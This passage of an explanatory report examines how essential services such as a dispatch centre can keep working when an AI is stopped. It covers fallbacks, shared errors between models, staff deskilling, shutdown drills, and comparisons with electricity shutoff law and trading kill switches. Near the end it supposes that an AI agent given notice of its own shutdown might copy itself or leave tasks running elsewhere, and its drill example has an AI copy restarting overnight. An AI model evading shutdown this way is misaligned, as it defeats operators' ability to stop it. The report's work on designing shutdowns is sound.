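In Petrie's design, the allowance returns to zero when a chip loses power, so the chip can't resume work without a new licence. This would prevent an AI from restarting after officials restore the electricity, but it would also slow recovery from an accident like the one in London, because every chip would need a new licence before hospitals could get their services back.

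Expiring permission also conflicts with the lesson Google and Cloudflare drew from their outages. Both plan to make more of their systems "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check breaks. Expiring permission has to block requests when its check breaks, or anyone who disables the check can keep the AI running. One compromise is to let routine checks, such as billing limits, fail open and to reserve expiring permission for models that could cause serious harm. It probably isn't worth the risk for a dispatch centre's ranking model, because the centre can stop its own copies and a failed renewal could leave callers waiting.

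### Recovery that switches to a different system

The operator can mark a model as withdrawn, so that automatic recovery software no longer restarts it or sends it traffic, and name a replacement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes off-switches that pass a task to a specialised risk-reducing system after a shutdown. In the dispatch supervisor's case, the next call could go to a person with question cards instead of another faulty copy.

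The operator has to pay for a second system that it may rarely use, and keep it ready for the full load. In the London outage, the neighbouring zones did not have enough spare capacity for the work redirected to them. The software that redirects the work also needs testing. A fault in Google's system sent a small number of new jobs to the zone that had just lost power. After a deliberate stop, a similar error could send calls back to the model that the supervisor had withdrawn.

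## How can an essential service continue when its AI is stopped?

An essential service can continue if its fallback has enough capacity for the urgent work and survives whatever stopped the AI. An operator that has such a fallback when it installs an AI may lose it later, and the loss won't show while the AI is running. The operator may cut staff, the remaining staff may fall out of practice, or the backup AI may turn out to have the same fault as the main one.

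### Four fallbacks

A dispatch centre has four kinds of fallback, and it can combine a reduced service with any of the other three. The switching times below are rough estimates.

| Fallback | Switching time | Capacity | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Minutes with trained staff on shift, hours if the centre has to call them in | Low, and fixed by the number of staff | Wages and practice | Too few people, or people who have lost the skill |
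| Earlier version | Minutes if it is still running, longer if engineers must reinstall it | Up to the full load | Testing and spare servers | It has the same fault, or the provider is down |
| Another supplier's model | Minutes if connected and tested, days or weeks if not | Up to the full load, if the supplier has room | A second contract and repeated testing | It makes the same mistakes, or uses the same data centre |
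| Reduced service | Minutes, if staff know whom to serve first | Urgent calls only | Harm to callers who wait | Staff can't tell which calls are urgent, or waiting callers get worse |

The best fallback depends on why the AI stopped. If an update caused the trouble with accents, restoring the previous version may fix it within minutes. But that won't help if the previous version learned the same fault from the same data, or if an order closes the provider. Another supplier's model would still be available under that order, but not under an order against every model of its kind. Manual work remains possible in all these cases, but it is slow, and keeping it ready is expensive.

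A fallback that works during one stoppage can fail during another. Opus 4.8 was an obvious replacement when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June. But during an outage on 3 September, most Claude models recovered before Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, according to 9to5Google. An operator that had chosen Opus 4.8 as its fallback after June would have been among the last to regain service.

Switching suppliers quickly takes preparation. Ticong (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that software built for one company's model switches automatically only if engineers have set this up in advance. The second supplier also needs spare capacity. If a popular model disappears, all its customers look for a replacement on the same day, so a centre that has not reserved capacity may have to wait.

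### How many people the centre needs

Suppose the dispatch centre has grown and now lets its AI handle some calls from start to finish. Each hour 1,000 calls arrive, of which 350 are urgent. The AI handles 600 calls, and 20 call-takers handle 20 each, or 400 in total. If the supervisor stops the AI, the call-takers can answer all 350 urgent calls and 50 of the others. The remaining 600 callers get poor service, since they have to wait or ring another number, but none of their calls are urgent.

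This works only if the staff know which calls are urgent. If they answered calls in order of arrival, they would reach 40% of the 350 urgent callers and miss 210. Sorting also takes time. Twenty people have 1,200 working minutes in an hour, and the urgent calls take 1,050 of them at three minutes each. That leaves 150 minutes to sort 1,000 calls, or nine seconds per call. A recorded menu could sort calls that quickly, but a call-taker with a set of question cards probably couldn't.

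Now suppose the AI works well for two years. It takes over more calls until it handles 760 an hour, and the centre cuts its staff to 12 per shift. On an ordinary day, callers notice no difference. The supervisor can still stop the AI as before, but doing so is now dangerous because her staff can answer only 240 calls an hour, leaving 110 urgent calls unanswered even if the sorting is perfect.

The staff cut also changes when she should stop the AI. With 20 staff, stopping it leaves no urgent call unanswered, so she can do so as soon as she suspects a serious fault. With 12, stopping it leaves 110 urgent calls an hour unanswered. If a mishandled call is about as harmful as an unanswered one, she may have good reason to keep running an AI that mishandles 50 an hour.

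The centre needs at least 18 people to cover the urgent calls. Adding six people around the clock to the 12 already on shift takes 52,560 paid hours a year, which costs about $2.1 million at an assumed $40 an hour. Calling in off-duty staff is cheaper, but if they take 90 minutes to arrive, 165 urgent calls go unanswered in that time. A manager who has never seen the AI stop will find the $2.1 million hard to justify, especially if a second AI seems to offer the same protection for less.

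### Is a second AI a real backup?

If two AIs each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if a failure of one makes the other 30% likely to fail, both fail together 0.3% of the time, or about 26 hours a year, which is 30 times as long. The second AI is still worth having, because a single AI would be out for about 88 hours a year.

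Even 0.3% understates the risk after a deliberate stop. When the supervisor switches off an AI because it misjudges accents, the first failure has already happened, so the relevant figure is the chance that the second AI has the same fault, which is 30% in this example.

#### Outages at several suppliers

AI services can go down together even when competing companies run them. On 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed a little over an hour later. Ticong compared the companies' incident records and found that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) described outages as common but a simultaneous failure of all three as unusual.

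The causes of the outages may have been partly linked. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic had signed an agreement to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, so Claude and Grok can depend on the same company's data centres. Anthropic said only that an infrastructure problem caused its outage, and OpenAI reported a routing error. As of the next day, nobody had confirmed a common cause, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

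ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that some users suspected a different link. They thought people might have overloaded ChatGPT by rushing to it when Claude and Grok were down. OpenAI's explanation does not mention this, but an operator should consider it when choosing a second supplier, and should also ask both suppliers which data centres they use.

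Outages are also becoming more frequent. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that the number of days with severe disruption across six AI and cloud services rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. The count is based on users' complaints, so it is a better measure of how widely people noticed the disruptions than of how long each service was down.

#### Mistakes that models share

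A second AI that answers promptly but makes the same mistake as the first is a worse problem than an outage, because it is less obvious. Several recent studies suggest that such shared mistakes are common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Wrong answers chosen at random would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did accurate models from different companies. This is a problem for an operator choosing a replacement for its AI, because the most accurate alternative is likely to share the most mistakes with it.

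Models also share errors in specialised work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not show which one.

Adding models doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Kohli calculated that the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The same measure gave 5.8 for human annotators, which supports keeping people as a fallback. Some items were ambiguous,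 and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the result.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. No model solved 17 of them, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. At least one model answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions correctly, but when Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, every model failed on ten. Choosing one of a few priority levels for a call resembles multiple choice, so at least one model in a large pool will usually get it right. But a centre has only one or two backups, and a model that picked the right level by luck is no more likely to get the next call right.

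Buying from a different supplier does reduce the overlap, though by less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models fail together:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. If both error rates are 1%, a joint failure rate of 0.3% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29.

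That is close to what they measured. They tested 15 open models on true and false claims, partly by reading the models' internal activity. With one method of reading it, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. If each model were wrong 1% of the time, both would fail together 0.37% of the time in the first case and 0.27% in the second. In the experiment, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. A second method gave 8.4% and 8.9%, so it was uncertain whether mixing families helps or hurts. The models in these tests were wrong far more than 1% of the time, and the correlation may differ for rarer errors.

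None of these studies used emergency calls, and part of the overlap in errors arises because some questions are hard for every model. A centre can measure the overlap between its own AIs by testing the second on recorded calls with known outcomes. If the first AI misjudged 40 of those calls and the second misjudges 12 of the same 40, the backup has about a 30% chance of repeating an error made by the first.

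The centre can check for some faults even without known outcomes. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about pairs of claims that cannot both be true, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and its reverse. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Similarly, the centre could play each AI the same call in two accents. If an AI gives the two versions different priorities, at least one is wrong. The test would not catch an AI that gives chest pain the same, overly low priority in every accent.

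A backup also needs regular checks because its quality can change without any announcement. In August 2025, three infrastructure faults began to degrade Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and the company did not start investigating until late August. If a standby AI had such a fault while nobody was using it, there would be no complaints to reveal it.

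### Do people keep the skills they need?

Having enough people on shift doesn't help if they have become much slower or less accurate. The 20 call-takers usually handle 20 calls an hour each, and each must handle at least 17.5 to cover the urgent calls. If they slow down by more than an eighth, some urgent calls go unanswered.

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out possible growths. They compared examinations performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after, more than 1,400 in total. Doctors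 found an adenoma in 28.4% of the examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of those after.

The 95% confidence interval for that fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the effect could be small or very large. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

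The study cannot show that the AI caused the decline. It compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to work with the AI, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a later colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study's results as a sign that doctors learn from working with AI.

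It is therefore unclear whether call-takers would lose their skill, or how fast. But the decline in the Polish study appeared within three months, which is a reason to check more often than once a year. The centre could have every call-taker rank some calls by hand each month and track their speed and accuracy. It would lose little by checking, and if either measure fell, it could retrain people before it needed them to rank calls without the AI.

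### What current guidance asks of operators

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published in December 2025 with eight other agencies from seven countries, including the United States. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals. Software that ranks calls doesn't quite fit this definition, but a dispatch centre could apply most of the advice.

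The principles ask operators to make sure any process that uses AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they go back to a system without it. A dispatch centre might set that threshold at two misranked cardiac arrests in a day. The supervisor then doesn't have to argue for a shutdown in the middle of a shift.

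Operators should also list their AI components and everything that relies on them, and their incident plans should include steps for bypassing or replacing an AI. When they buy equipment with built-in AI, they should negotiate the conditions under which its AI features can be turned off, and keep the ability to turn them off themselves. Otherwise, a power company might discover in an emergency that only the manufacturer can disable a feature.

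CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. They recommend that staff learn to check the AI's output by other means, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. They judge that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. An operator that followed this advice would have less to replace if its AI were stopped, because the AI would only be advising people who still made the decisions.

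The principles are voluntary and set no staffing levels, switching times or minimum capacity. A centre that cut its staff from 20 to 12 could truthfully say that it still had a manual fallback, even though that fallback would miss 110 urgent calls an hour.

Advice for other businesses comes mostly from analysts and the trade press. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester told ITPro that companies should use several models, prepare fallback procedures and stop assuming that the most advanced AI services will always be available. According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), government shutdown orders put a business at risk unless another model can take over immediately. Because models often share mistakes, an operator of an essential service should keep its manual fallback even if it has a second model.

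### How to run a shutdown drill

A drill shows whether a fallback works before anyone depends on it. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model and checking that employees can finish the same task without requesting new access, rewriting their instructions to the AI or waiting for engineers. A dispatch centre also has to measure what happens to callers. The invented results below are for a drill with 20 call-takers and a recorded menu that sorts the calls.

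| Measure | How to take it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the supervisor's order to the last call the AI handles | 4 minutes |
| Completeness of the stop | Any copy, task or connection of the AI that is still active in the next 24 hours | One of three copies restarts overnight |
| Service retained | Share of urgent calls that staff answer within the required time | 98% in the first hour |
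| Time until the fallback fails | From the stop until that share falls below the centre's standard | 2 hours 40 minutes |

The AI handles ten calls a minute, so it would deal with another 40 callers in the four minutes after the order. If the fault is serious, the centre may want to disconnect the AI from the phone lines first and shut it down afterwards. The overnight restart matters more, because a supervisor who checked only that the AI had stopped taking calls would have recorded a success, and the faulty model would have been taking calls again the next morning.

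The first hour went well because all 20 people were working. After 2 hours and 40 minutes a third person took a break, which left 17 people who could handle 340 calls an hour, ten fewer than the urgent calls arriving. The same failure can happen if about 8% of the 600 non-urgent callers get worse while waiting and ring back as urgent, which would use up the spare capacity of 50 calls an hour. A one-hour drill would have missed both problems, and a real stop can last for days. This centre would need to call in relief staff as soon as it stopped the AI.

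A drill can harm callers, so the centre should start with recorded calls, then try a quiet hour with extra staff on standby. It should also decide beforehand what will end the drill, such as an urgent call waiting too long. A quiet hour makes the fallback look stronger than it is, so the centre eventually has to test a busy one, with enough people in reserve to step in. The centre can end a drill by turning the AI back on, but it shouldn't count on this, because in a real shutdown the AI may be too dangerous to restart.

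The results also go out of date, so the centre should repeat the drill after a staffing cut, a change of supplier or a major update to either AI. If it had run the drill before reducing the shift from 20 people to 12, it would have learned about the 110 unanswered calls in time to reconsider.

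## How do electricity laws combine a duty to supply with a duty to cut power?

California's electricity companies must keep power flowing, but must also cut it when their lines are likely to start a fire. The state's utility regulator found both duties in the same two sections of law. It then spent more than a decade deciding when a company may cut power and what it owes the people who lose it. Conversely, a federal law lets the government order a power plant to keep running even if another law would stop it.

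### One statute, two duties

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Petition to Modify Decision 09-09-030 and Adopting Fire Safety Requirements* (2012) treats safety as part of the service a company must provide. Section 451 of the Public Utilities Code, the source of the duty to serve described earlier, requires service that will "promote the safety, health, comfort, and convenience" of customers, employees and the public. Section 399.2(a) requires each company to keep operating its grid safely and reliably. Keeping a line live while it falls into dry brush does not meet the requirements of either section, so the duty to operate safely obliges the company to switch the line off.

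The Commission first took this position in 2009, when it refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric cut power whenever winds reached set speeds, such as a sustained 35 miles per hour. The company had asked for this authority after strong, dry Santa Ana winds caused dozens of fires in Southern California in October 2007. The fires burned 780 square miles and killed 17 people, and power lines reportedly started several of the worst. The Commission refused because the company had not shown that the benefit of preventing fires outweighed the costs and risks to people without electricity. But it added that the company could already cut power in an emergency without asking, and that the Commission might review any such decision afterwards.

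The company had no firm obligation to warn or help customers when it used its emergency authority to cut power. Disability Rights Advocates, a legal group, asked the Commission to create one. Southern California Edison, a neighbouring utility, objected that staff dealing with a dangerous line should not have to decide whether the danger justified skipping the warning. The Commission sided with the advocates in 2012, but required notice and help only where "feasible and appropriate". Hospitals, water districts and people on life support should get as much warning as possible. Once the power is off, restoring it comes before any other help.

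The 2012 decision also made a shutoff a last resort. Traffic signals, water pumps and medical equipment stop working without electricity, so the Commission presumes that power should stay on, and the company has to prove that cutting it was necessary. The company should use milder measures if it can. For example, it can use sensitive relays that cut power within milliseconds of a line falling, or disable reclosers, which automatically restore power after a fault. Restoring power automatically is useful after a branch brushes a line, but it can start a fire if the line is lying in dry grass. Recovery software creates the same problem when it restarts an AI that was deliberately stopped.

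Commission staff wanted to ban shutoffs at wind speeds below 91 miles per hour because they believed state rules required the lines to withstand winds up to that speed. The company replied that it had designed most of its lines for gusts of 56 miles per hour. The Commission refused the ban because lines could fail below 91 miles per hour whatever the rules required, and forcing the company to keep those lines live would endanger people. It left the decision to shut off power to the company, which alone knew its equipment and the local weather well enough to decide in real time.

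The company must notify the Commission within 12 hours of shutting off power. Within ten business days of the shutoff ending, it must report why it acted, whom it disconnected and what warning it gave. The Commission may then decide whether the shutoff was reasonable and whether the company is exempt from liability for the interruption. This works like a safe harbour, except that the company finds out whether it qualifies only after it has acted.

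### Statewide rules

The Commission extended these requirements to PG&E and the state's other investor-owned electricity companies in 2018. That November a PG&E line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The fire gave PG&E a strong reason to use shutoffs, and other companies had equally strong reasons. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting De-Energization (Public Safety Power Shutoff) Guidelines (Phase 1 Guidelines)* (2019) made the rules more specific. Companies should warn emergency services and critical facilities 48 to 72 hours ahead where possible, and other customers 24 to 48 hours ahead. Everyone should get another warning one to four hours before the power goes off.

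Companies must make extra efforts to reach "medical baseline" customers, who receive additional low-cost electricity because they depend on medical equipment. A later rule requires companies to restore power within 24 hours after the dangerous weather ends, unless that would be unsafe. They have to inspect the lines first, so the power may stay off well after the wind drops.

A company must also weigh the dangers of an outage against the fire risk before it cuts power. Since 2018, state law has required it to include shutoff procedures in a wildfire plan that regulators review. It must still report shutoffs to regulators. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission*, about a two-day shutoff in December 2024, has separate sections on how the company decided to cut power and on which customers lost power, where and for how long.

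### October 2019

PG&E cut power under these rules on a very large scale in October 2019. On 9 October it began disconnecting about 730,000 accounts in northern and central California. It disconnected about 180,000 on 23 October and more than 900,000 from 26 October, including many it had already disconnected that month. One account often serves a whole household, so the two largest shutoffs each affected roughly two million people or more. Most people in the first shutoff had power again within three days, but parts of the state had none for most of a week at the end of the month. Courthouse News' *PG&E ducks negligence suit over wildfire prevention shutoffs* reports that Anthony Gantner, who lives in the Napa Valley, went without power for eight or nine days during the shutoffs.

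Michael Wara, an energy researcher at Stanford University, estimated that cutting power to 800,000 accounts for two days could cost up to $2.5 billion, or about $3,100 per account. Businesses would bear most of this cost. The figure is rough because such estimates depend heavily on surveys of what customers expect an outage to cost them.

The benefit of a shutoff is even harder to measure. After the first one, PG&E found more than 100 places where wind had damaged its equipment or blown something into it. San Diego's records of two windstorms list 149 failures on the local power company's lines and three fires that those failures are suspected of starting. At that rate, 100 failures would cause about two fires. But those three fires burned 323 square miles in total, so preventing even one could justify a very expensive shutoff.

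The shutoffs also failed to prevent the Kincade Fire, which broke out in Sonoma County on 23 October and destroyed more than 370 buildings. PG&E had cut power to the local lines in the area but left a high-voltage transmission line on, and state investigators found that this line had started the fire.

*Gantner v. PG&E Corp* (Liu, 2023) recounts the regulator's findings that PG&E's website failed, its outage maps were inaccurate and about 50,000 customers, including around 1,100 medical baseline customers, received no advance notice of power shutoffs. The regulator fined PG&E more than $106 million in 2021, but counted $86 million in bill credits that customers had already received towards the total.

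A separate investigation found that PG&E had not identified the possible dangers of cutting the power or weighed them against the fire risk, although this comparison was supposed to justify each shutoff. *CPUC faults utilities for failing to protect public safety* (Larson, 2021) reports that the regulator found Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric had also broken its rules in many of their 2019 shutoffs.

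### Who pays for a justified shutoff

Gantner sued PG&E for $2.5 billion on behalf of customers who lost power in the shutoffs. He argued that PG&E had neglected its grid for decades and would not have needed the shutoffs if it had maintained the grid properly. He didn't claim that the shutoffs were unnecessary given the grid's condition, or that they broke the rules.

The California Supreme Court ruled in November 2023 that the suit could not proceed. State law lets customers sue a utility for unlawful acts, but it also bars most courts from interfering with the Commission's work. The Commission had already set a test for shutoffs, and a damages award would have penalised PG&E regardless of whether it had met that test. Bloomberg Law's *Top California Court Curbs PG&E-Induced Blackout Liability* (2023) quotes the court's concern that such suits could bring outside considerations into decisions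 about shutoffs. A company that expected to owe billions in damages after every shutoff might leave the power on when safety required cutting it.

The ruling does not give PG&E general immunity. The court did not decide whether the company is protected by its terms of service, which excuse any shutoff that is necessary for safety in its "sole opinion". It also left open whether customers can sue after the Commission has found that a shutoff broke the rules, which might help the 50,000 people who got no warning.

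Gantner's complaint still has some force, because a company that lets its lines decay will need more shutoffs, and after this ruling it owes customers no damages for them as long as each one is justified when it happens. The Commission can fine the company for poor maintenance, but customers depend on it to do so. By contrast, California courts can make a utility pay for fire damage caused by its equipment even if it was not negligent. A utility therefore has a much stronger financial reason to cut the power than to keep it on, which helps explain why the Commission insists that shutoffs be a last resort.

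### The cost of leaving the power on

On 8 August 2023 a windstorm brought down power lines in Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui. Hawaiian Electric had no programme for cutting power before dangerous winds. Fire investigators concluded that electricity returning to a broken line that morning ignited dry vegetation. Firefighters believed they had put the fire out, but it flared up again in the afternoon, destroyed most of the town and killed 102 people. In 2024 Hawaiian Electric started a shutoff programme and agreed to pay $1.99 billion of a $4 billion settlement, without admitting liability.

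A rough calculation suggests that preventing such a fire could justify a hundred unnecessary shutoffs. If Lahaina had 6,000 accounts and each lost $3,100, as in Wara's estimate, a two-day shutoff would have cost about $19 million. A hundred such shutoffs would have cost less than Hawaiian Electric's share of the settlement, even without counting the deaths from the fire.

The calculation relies on hindsight. Hawaiian Electric could not have known which town would burn, so it would have had to disconnect other windy areas too. After the fire, the company also pointed out that Lahaina's water pumps needed electricity, so a shutoff could have left firefighters without water. A company can address that risk by giving the pumps backup power before the fire season, but this is much harder to arrange on the morning of a storm.

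### Have shutoffs become smaller?

PG&E's shutoffs shrank quickly after 2019. They affected about two million accounts that year, 650,000 in 2020 and 80,000 in 2021, counting an account each time it lost power. The count fell to zero in 2022, then rose to a few thousand in 2023 and tens of thousands in 2024.

Better targeting explains part of the decline. PG&E installed hundreds of weather stations and many more switches, so it could disconnect a windy ridge without cutting power to the town below. Milder autumn winds in some years also helped, and nobody can say exactly how much of the decline would have happened anyway. The smaller shutoffs were not always well run, and Liu notes that regulators proposed a $12 million fine for PG&E's violations in 2020.

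Counting only planned shutoffs overstates the improvement for customers, because unplanned outages replaced some of them. In 2021 PG&E began using very sensitive settings that cut power to a line within a tenth of a second of a fault, much like the alternative the Commission had recommended in 2012. The company reported about two-thirds fewer fires on lines with these settings in 2022. But the settings also caused more than 2,000 outages that year, and hospitals could not be warned in advance because the outages began with unpredictable faults, such as a squirrel touching a wire.

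Even with better-targeted shutoffs, a utility can leave a dangerous line on. In January 2025 Southern California Edison cut power to many neighbourhoods during a windstorm but left the power on in transmission lines above Altadena, near Los Angeles. The Eaton Fire began close to those lines and killed 19 people. Edison has acknowledged that its equipment may have started the fire.

### Orders to keep a power plant running

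During a war, or an emergency such as a sudden shortage of electricity, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Energy Secretary order a plant to generate or a grid to connect to its neighbours, without notice or a hearing.

Such an order can force a plant to break pollution rules. A Virginia coal plant that ran under one in 2005 later paid a fine for exceeding its limits. *House Report 112-586* (2012) contains an early version of the solution Congress enacted in 2015. The current text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824a*.

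Suppose an oil-fired plant has used up the hours its pollution permit allows when a heat wave hits. If the Secretary orders it to run, the order must cover only the hours needed to meet the emergency, comply with environmental law as far as practicable and minimise environmental damage. The plant's owner does not violate environmental law by doing what is necessary to follow the order, and nobody can sue or prosecute the owner under that law for doing so. This protection holds even if a court later strikes the order down, so the owner doesn't have to judge whether the order is lawful before obeying it.

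An order that may conflict with environmental law expires within 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must first consult the federal agency responsible for the environmental interest at stake. That agency can set conditions to limit the damage. The Secretary can reject a condition that would prevent the order from dealing with the emergency, but must explain why publicly.

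For most of section 202(c)'s history, the government used it for short periods. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events since 2000, 23 of them hurricanes, heat waves and other weather. A 2023 order in Texas applied for four hours on each of two days. The longest series of orders ran from June 2017 to March 2019, while a company in Virginia built a transmission line.

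In 2025 the Energy Department began using the section to stop old plants from closing. Its first order, on 23 May, covered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, eight days before the plant was due to shut. The owner had planned the closure for years, and the state regulator and regional grid operator had approved the plant's replacement. By June 2026 the department had delayed the retirement of seven plants in six states. The grid operators do not appear to have asked for any of these orders.

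The department argues that the plants are needed. Its *DOE Order No. 202-26-40* (2026), which renewed an order for a Pennsylvania plant, cites grid operators' reports that plants under such orders made "material contributions" during a severe winter storm in January. These reports are evidence that the plants were useful, but it is harder to show that there was an emergency only the federal government could handle.

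On 11 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the stricter test and struck down the first Campbell order. *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) holds that the section covers a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that requires immediate action by the department specifically. States normally decide which plants open and close, and the court found that a long-planned retirement did not justify overriding them.

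By then that order had been out of force for a year, and the department had replaced it five times. Its seventh order, issued on 13 November, runs until 12 February 2027. The plant's owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*), which is over half a million dollars a day. A group of states led by West Virginia asked the full court to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). On 8 December, Howland (2026) reported in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* that the court had rejected the department's own attempt to overturn the ruling.

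A 90-day limit is therefore weak if officials can renew an order faster than a court can review it. Two bills in Congress would tighten the section. S. 4337 would allow the department to delay a retirement only if the grid operator asked and nothing else would meet the emergency. H.R. 7977 would apply the 90-day expiry to every order. The Congressional Research Service's October update listed both bills only as introduced. They will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

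Some of the 2026 orders also apply to data centres. One from 18 May, listed in the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), let PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern US, call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites for three days. Section 202(c) has no rule for cases where other officials need those generators off to stop an AI, because its protection covers only environmental law.

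### Where the comparison with AI fails

Engineers can estimate the danger from a power line in high wind. San Diego Gas & Electric estimated that about 30 in a million of its strongest new poles would fail in 60 mph winds, and about 2,700 in a million in 90 mph winds. Forecasters can often predict such winds days ahead, which is why California can ask for 48 hours' notice of a power cut. Nobody can forecast when an update will make a dispatch AI misjudge callers' accents, and the fault may go unnoticed for weeks.

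Advance notice of a shutoff protects electricity customers in California, but it could make a dangerous AI harder to stop. PG&E can announce its plans to millions of people without making a power line any harder to switch off, whereas an AI agent with access to notice of its own shutdown might copy itself or leave tasks running elsewhere.

The danger from wind ends when the weather changes. Crews then inspect the lines and restore power, usually within a day or two. But a faulty model stays faulty until someone finds the cause, so an operator may need its fallback for weeks.

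California could also leave the decision to cut power to one company because that company knew both its lines and its customers. An AI provider may understand a fault in its model without knowing that a dispatch centre depends on that model. The centre knows how many callers are waiting but may be unable to tell whether the model's next answer will be wrong.

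## How do trading, nuclear and banking rules require both continuity and a way to stop?

Trading, nuclear power and banking all have written rules on when a duty to keep operating gives way to a duty to stop, or the reverse. In EU markets, a firm that must keep quoting prices can cancel all its orders at once, and it is excused from quoting if a technical fault makes it unsafe to continue. A US nuclear plant must shut down by a fixed deadline when certain safety equipment fails, but the regulator can hold off enforcing the deadline if a shutdown would not improve safety. European supervisors can make banks stop using a technology supplier, but only slowly and with time for the banks to find another.

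### Quoting prices and cancelling orders

A market maker offers both to buy and to sell the same share, and earns the small difference between the two prices. Other investors can then trade without waiting for someone who wants the opposite trade. Many market makers use algorithms to quote these prices. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, requires firms that do so to sign an agreement with the exchange and, except in exceptional circumstances, to keep quoting for a set proportion of its trading hours.

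*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/578* (2017) sets that share at a minimum of 50% of each day's continuous trading, excluding the opening and closing auctions. The duty applies only to firms that already choose to quote competitive buy and sell prices for at least half the day, on half the trading days in a month.

The duty to be able to stop applies more widely, to every investment firm that trades by algorithm. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires each firm to have "kill functionality", a way to cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" immediately in an emergency, on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm sent each order, so it can cancel a faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

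After a firm cancels its orders, its algorithm could still send new ones. Article 14 therefore requires the firm's business continuity plan to also include arrangements for shutting down the algorithm, alongside backup sites and staff training. The firm must be able to shut the algorithm down "without creating disorderly trading conditions", and it must test the plan every year.

The plan also has to cover what the firm will do with the trades the algorithm made before it was stopped.

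Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012 because it was slow to stop a faulty trading system. After an update, one of its servers was still running old code and began making unintended trades. Engineers tried to fix this by removing the new code from the servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to them. Returning to an earlier version is usually a mild measure, but here it made things worse because the earlier version was the faulty one.

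The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires an exchange to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to delete them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator suspends trading.

### A trading day with a fault in it

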